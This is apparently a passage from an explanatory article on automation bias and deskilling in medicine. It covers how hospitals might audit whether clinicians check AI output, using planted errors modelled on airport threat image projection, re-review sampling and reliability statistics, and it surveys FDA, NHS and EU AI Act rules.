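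In Japan, Okumura and colleagues put AI in half of a hospital's colonoscopy rooms and followed the hospital's doctors for three years. They report in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so this is weak evidence that AI had no harmful effect.

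*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the study, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and more large adenomas. The letter argues that the difference is too large to be chance, but the study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that matching did not remove. Either way, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could stay steady while she got worse at finding the growths that matter most.

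### Trainees and work without AI

Never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) could be a bigger problem than deskilling (losing one), because a trainee has no earlier skill to fall back on. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that if AI always produces the first list of possible diagnoses, trainees never practise producing one. It compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. The concern is reasonable, since programmers who had access to AI while learning a new library learned less about it.

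In colonoscopy, though, the little evidence available suggests the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better when they later worked independently. With so few doctors, a couple of talented trainees could explain the result. But a real benefit is plausible, because an AI that marks a polyp shows the trainee exactly what she overlooked and so helps her learn what to look for, whereas an LLM that supplies a finished diagnosis may spare her the reasoning she is supposed to be learning. Mori and colleagues make no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn the basic skills first.

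In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled "AI-off" periods, either in routine work or in simulation, to prepare doctors for when the tool fails. They argue that practising a task less isn't harmful in itself once a tool does it reliably, as with calculators and autopilot, but that it becomes dangerous if the tool fails and nobody can work without it.

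The Polish study offers weak support for having doctors regularly work without AI. After AI was introduced, its doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. If AI caused the drop, frequent work without AI did not prevent it. Switching the AI off may not be enough unless doctors also go back to searching the whole bowel themselves, and feedback on what they missed might help them do that.

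Working without AI can also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a hospital switched the AI off for one colonoscopy in ten, it would find adenomas in about 0.8 fewer patients per 100. To make up for that, practicing without AI would have to improve doctors' detection rate in the other nine colonoscopies by 0.9 points. Switching the AI off would do little harm to patients of the experienced Norwegian doctors, whom it didn't detectably help. Practicing on recorded examinations avoids the risk to patients, and the hospital could choose recordings with growths that the AI is known to miss.

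Cases without AI can also show whether a doctor's skill is declining, provided the cases compared are similar. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that doctors are likely to get more AI support on harder cases, so a doctor who uses AI heavily and later does badly may just have had more difficult patients. To distinguish this from declining skill, the framework it proposes would periodically give doctors comparable cases without AI and account for their past performance on such cases.

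## How can a hospital audit whether its clinicians check AI output?

Test cases without AI can show whether a doctor would recognise a wrong answer. To find out whether she looks for wrong answers in AI drafts before signing them, a hospital has to measure her reviews. Most AI auditing measures the software instead. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, a review of methods used in medical imaging, groups them by the software property they address: correctness, relevance, robustness, fairness or interpretability.

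The number of AI errors that reach patients depends on both the software's error rate and how often clinicians catch its errors. If a share $p$ of outputs is wrong and clinicians catch a share $h$ of those, the share still wrong after review is $p(1-h)$. Suppose an update cuts the AI's error rate from 4% to 2%, but clinicians, who now trust it more, catch 50% of errors instead of 80%. The share of outputs still wrong after review rises from 0.8% to 1%, although an audit of the software would show that errors had halved.

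### What routine records can show

The override rate, or how often clinicians reject the AI's advice, is easy to get from software logs. It mixes justified rejections with false alarms. If clinicians wrongly reject a share $f$ of correct outputs,

$$\text{override rate} = p\,h + (1-p)\,f$$

A hospital that knows only the override rate can't work out the other three numbers. The departments in this invented example all override the AI 3% of the time.

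| Department | AI error rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 90% | 0.3% | 3 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 1.25% | 180 |
| C | 3% | 3% | 3% | 29 |

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that clinicians reject, could be the same in a department with a good AI and careful doctors, one with a poor AI and doctors who hardly check it, and one whose doctors reject outputs more or less at random. A hospital can learn somewhat more from a change in the rate. If it falls from 8% to 2% while the software and the patients stay the same, clinicians are catching fewer errors, raising fewer false alarms, or both.

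A hospital learns more from the share of drafts that clinicians sign unedited if it also knows how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose an independent review finds errors in 31% of an AI scribe's notes, and clinicians sign 90% of the notes unedited. Even if they fixed every error in the notes they edited, at least 21% of all notes entered the record with an error. A high share of edited drafts proves much less, since many of the doctors in Biro's simulation edited a draft but left the serious error in.

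The time between opening a note and signing it is informative mainly when it is very short. A clinician who opens a 400-word note for the first time and signs it five seconds later has not read it. But a 60-second minimum would not ensure that clinicians read the note, because they could leave it open while answering email.

The most promising routine measure is how often clinicians agreed with the AI in cases where it later proved wrong. But whether anyone discovers the AI's mistake can depend on whether the clinician agreed with it. Suppose an AI misses 100 breast cancers, and radiologists find 40 of them. Biopsies soon confirm those 40. Of the other 60, perhaps 20 are discovered within a year. The hospital then knows of only 60 cancers that the AI missed, so its radiologists seem to have caught 67% of the AI's misses when they actually caught 40%.

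The bias is in the opposite direction when the AI wrongly marks healthy women. If the AI marks 100 healthy women and radiologists dismiss 60 of the marks, those 60 women have no biopsy, and nothing proves the AI wrong. The radiologists recall the other 40 women, and further tests show that they are healthy. The records then contain 40 proven AI mistakes, and the radiologists agreed with the AI on all of them.

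Longer follow-up reduces the first problem. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, an interview study about AI in breast screening, recommends regularly tracking the AI's scores for mammograms that radiologists flagged, that led to a recall, or that preceded a cancer diagnosis within a set period. This tracking is meant to detect changes in the AI, but the same records would show some of the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

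### How airports plant threats

Airports use threat image projection (TIP) to test whether their staff notice threats. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The principle is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to suggestions, already familiar in 1964, for keeping radar operators and industrial inspectors efficient.

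Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe threat image projection in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software adds a fictional threat to the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it planted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag's image again without the planted threat. If it did not, staff inspect the bag itself. The system records whether the screener caught each planted threat, and European Union rules prescribe extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. Planting threats also means screeners see them more often, which should help them notice real ones.

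Buser and colleagues studied about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher than another's had about 1.5 times the odds of catching an item.

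TIP scores therefore help identify the better screeners, but they overstate how many real threats those screeners would find. Screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of smuggled objects, perhaps because some planted images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that unrealistic images could make the method less effective.

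Screeners who see threats only through TIP may also learn to assume, wrongly, that a bag is safe once the system tells them it planted no threat there. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend that airports keep doing covert tests.

For cabin bags, TIP measures catch rates but not false alarm rates, because a screener who raises an alarm when the system planted nothing may have found a real prohibited item. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% among 333 screeners. A screener who suspects a fifth of all bags will catch more planted guns than a colleague with equally good eyesight who suspects hardly any. Some checked-baggage systems solve this by showing complete images prepared in advance, including harmless ones.

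### A clinical version

In *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, Phelps, Callen and colleagues (2018) surveyed radiologists about being tested in a similar way with fictional patients. The survey covered quality checks in general, not AI, but a hospital could attach wrong AI advice to the fictional patients.

The hospital would begin by choosing which errors to insert into the AI's drafts. Of the radiologists surveyed, 87% wanted cases of typical difficulty, 71% wanted cases that a radiologist had previously missed, and 63% wanted some normal cases. The AI's past mistakes are useful because they resemble the ones it will make again. Invented errors need a trial run, in which a few clinicians try to pick out the altered drafts by style alone. If they succeed, the audit would measure how well clinicians spot tampering rather than whether they check the AI's output.

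The audit should report a separate catch rate for each kind of error, because an average of 80% could mean that clinicians catch every wrong dose but hardly any missing diagnoses. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* argues that an AI with more errors may be more useful than one with fewer, if the first AI's errors are obvious and the second's are subtle.

A hospital that plants errors in AI output to test its clinicians must keep those errors from reaching patients. Airports have an easier task when they test screeners, because the planted gun is only an image added to a bag's scan. For X-rays and patient messages, the safest option is to plant the error in a fictional patient's case, provided the system blocks any real prescription or appointment, leaves the case out of the hospital's statistics, and doesn't let it delay a real patient's scan.

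A hospital can't use fictional patients to audit how clinicians check notes on live consultations, because the clinician knows whom she has just seen. It would have to insert an error into the AI draft of a real note and keep the original. When the clinician tried to sign, the system would keep the altered version out of the record, show her the error and return the original for her to check. But she might read a wrong dose aloud to the patient before she signs, or a nurse might act on the draft, so errors that could do harm within minutes should be tested in a simulation instead.

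The system should reveal each planted error immediately, both for safety and because clinicians learn more while they still remember the case. The clinician should then check the original draft as carefully as any other, since it may contain a real error. In the survey, 55% of the radiologists wanted feedback immediately and 24% wanted it daily. For corrective action, 76% preferred a simple acknowledgement on the spot, and only 7% preferred a lesson followed by a test.

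Consent is easier to get if staff know about the programme in advance. Airport screeners know that TIP monitors them, but not which bags it will use. A hospital could likewise announce that it plants errors, keep the timing secret and agree with staff on who sees the results. Of the radiologists, 97% said that the radiologist should receive the feedback, but only 57% said that a radiology supervisor should.

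A hospital that uses the scores to punish people may get worse data. Clinicians can protect themselves by questioning everything, which raises both their catch rate and their false alarm rate, or by warning colleagues about the errors they have seen. Planted errors may also make clinicians trust the AI less, as Bainbridge warned of control-room operators. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the hospital plants errors in another 2% of outputs, clinicians see three times as many errors as usual, which probably raises their catch rate during the audit.

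A good score also doesn't show that clinicians check as carefully between tests. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed many more silent defects after seeing their first results, so the best guide to ordinary practice is how clinicians handle the errors a hospital plants before giving any feedback. Clinicians could easily prepare for an annual test week. Spreading a few errors over the year would leave them no obvious time to relax, though the audit would still measure people who know they may be tested.

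At the airport, catch rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from seeing the same images repeatedly. A hospital could separate the two by holding back some errors for later tests. If clinicians catch 90% of the old errors and 65% of comparable new ones, much of their apparent progress comes from remembering the old errors.

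### How many planted errors are enough?

If a clinician catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 80%, but she may have been lucky. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ tests, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 16 of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so she might miss two errors in five or fewer than one in ten. For 160 of 200, it runs from about 74% to 85%.

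If a hospital plants errors in 2% of AI outputs, a clinician who reviews 100 outputs a week sees 20 planted errors in ten weeks and 200 in almost two years. A department of 20 such clinicians sees 200 in five weeks. Those 200 tests need to include many different errors, because if the hospital reuses ten errors 20 times each, the result depends heavily on whether those ten happened to be easy to catch.

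Ranking individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from luck. They cite 0.7 as the minimum for a first impression, and at least 0.8, ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Making a test $k$ times as long changes its reliability from $r_1$ to

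$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

If 100 planted threats give a reliability of 0.7, it takes about 170 to reach 0.8 and almost 390 to reach 0.9. The airport's figures were similar at first, but by the last half-year, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 threats per screener, more than any of them had seen. This was because most screeners had become so good that their scores hardly differed. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

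A clinician who sees two planted errors a week would need about a year to reach 100 and almost four years to reach 390. Clinicians may differ from one another more than screeners do, which would reduce the number needed. Even so, a hospital should be very slow to discipline anyone for missing planted errors, though it can learn a lot about a department from them within weeks.

### Second readers and random re-review

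Planted errors may differ from the errors the AI makes on its own, so a hospital also needs to measure how many of the AI's own errors clinicians catch. One method is double reading, in which two clinicians review the same output. Many breast-screening programmes use double reading as a safeguard, but it can also serve as an audit if neither reader sees the other's corrections.

Suppose reader A finds 24 errors in a batch of notes, reader B finds 20, and 16 errors appear on both lists. A found 16 of B's 20, which suggests that A catches about 80% of all errors. The batch would then contain about 30 errors, and the two readers together found 28 of them.

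This estimate assumes that the errors A misses are no harder for B to find than any others. If the batch also contains 20 omissions that neither reader would notice, there are 50 errors and A caught only 48% of them. Two people who read the same fluent draft are likely to miss the same errors, so double reading will usually overstate the share of errors that clinicians catch.

Blinded re-review addresses part of this problem. The hospital draws a random sample of outputs, including those that clinicians signed unedited. A reviewer compares each original AI draft with the recording or the patient's chart, without knowing what the clinician changed, and lists the errors. The hospital then counts how many the clinician corrected. It has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, because strict and lenient standards can give very different totals.

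Finding enough errors takes a long time when they are rare. If 10% of drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer has to read about 2,000 drafts to find 200 with errors. At five minutes each, that takes 167 hours. If only 1% contain one, the reviewer has to read about 20,000 drafts, which takes almost 1,700 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a related result about auditing an AI model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. With $m$ labelled examples and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, no method can detect poor calibration when $m \times \varepsilon$, the average number of errors in the sample, is well below 1. Similarly, if a hospital draws 100 outputs from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no errors, in which case the hospital can learn nothing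 from it about how clinicians handle them.

Measuring calibration is costlier than detecting that something is wrong. Wang shows that, up to a logarithmic correction, the estimation error from a random sample can't shrink faster than

$$\left(\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $L$ describes how sharply calibration can vary with confidence. To keep this a fixed fraction of the error rate, $m$ has to grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so a tenfold drop in errors requires a hundred times as many examples. If auditors can choose which examples to test, $m$ needs to grow only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't cover human reviewers, whose catch rate is cheaper to estimate: the number of drafts to re-read grows tenfold when errors become ten times rarer. Planting errors avoids even this growth, because 200 planted errors cost the same however good the AI is.

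Software can reduce the amount of re-reading an audit requires. *RadCoT* describes an AI method that looks for errors in radiology reports and is better suited to checking finished reports than to live dictation. In testing, the method missed about a quarter of complex interpretive errors. A larger share of its warnings would be false in ordinary practice, where errors are rarer.

Suppose a similar checker examines 10,000 reports, 100 of which contain an error. It flags 75 of those and 5% of the sound reports, so the hospital has to re-read 570 reports instead of 10,000. Suppose also that clinicians had corrected 60 of the 75 flagged errors but only 5 of the 25 that the checker missed. Their catch rate would appear to be 80%, when it was actually 65%. Software and people may well overlook the same subtle errors, so the hospital should also re-read a random sample of the unflagged reports.

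### What the rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support software as medical devices. The law exempts software that meets four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the independent review condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

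FDA's guidance, unlike the law, is not binding. In it, FDA recommends that developers describe their data, methods and validation studies in plain language, and notes that some may need to do usability testing. FDA defines automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, but doesn't set a share of errors that clinicians should catch. It wrote the guidance for developers, so it doesn't tell hospitals to find out whether their doctors review the output when they have the chance, even though the exemption depends on a review that doctors may never do.

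In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance for hospitals. It recommends staff training, monitoring of AI tools in use and confidential reporting of safety problems, but sets no target for the share of AI errors that clinicians should catch. In England, NHS guidance on AI scribes, published in April 2025, relies on clinicians to review each draft. The guidance isn't law, but NHS organisations must follow separate safety standards that require them to assess the risks of new health software. A hospital that lists clinicians' review as a safeguard in that assessment has good reason to test whether the review works.

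The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on checking. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard, but the Article doesn't require evidence that overseers catch errors. It requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain remote biometric identification systems.

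*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's awareness requirement would be difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on developers for addressing causes of automation bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, a hospital can give a doctor a well-designed tool but only 15 seconds to review each result.

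Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. In 2026, the European Union set a starting date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices (Morgan Lewis, *Recent EU and UK medical devices developments*, 2026). A model already on the market by that date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly, so some hospitals may use exempt systems for years afterwards.

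The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed making medical-device law the main framework for these products. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 on revising that law, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).
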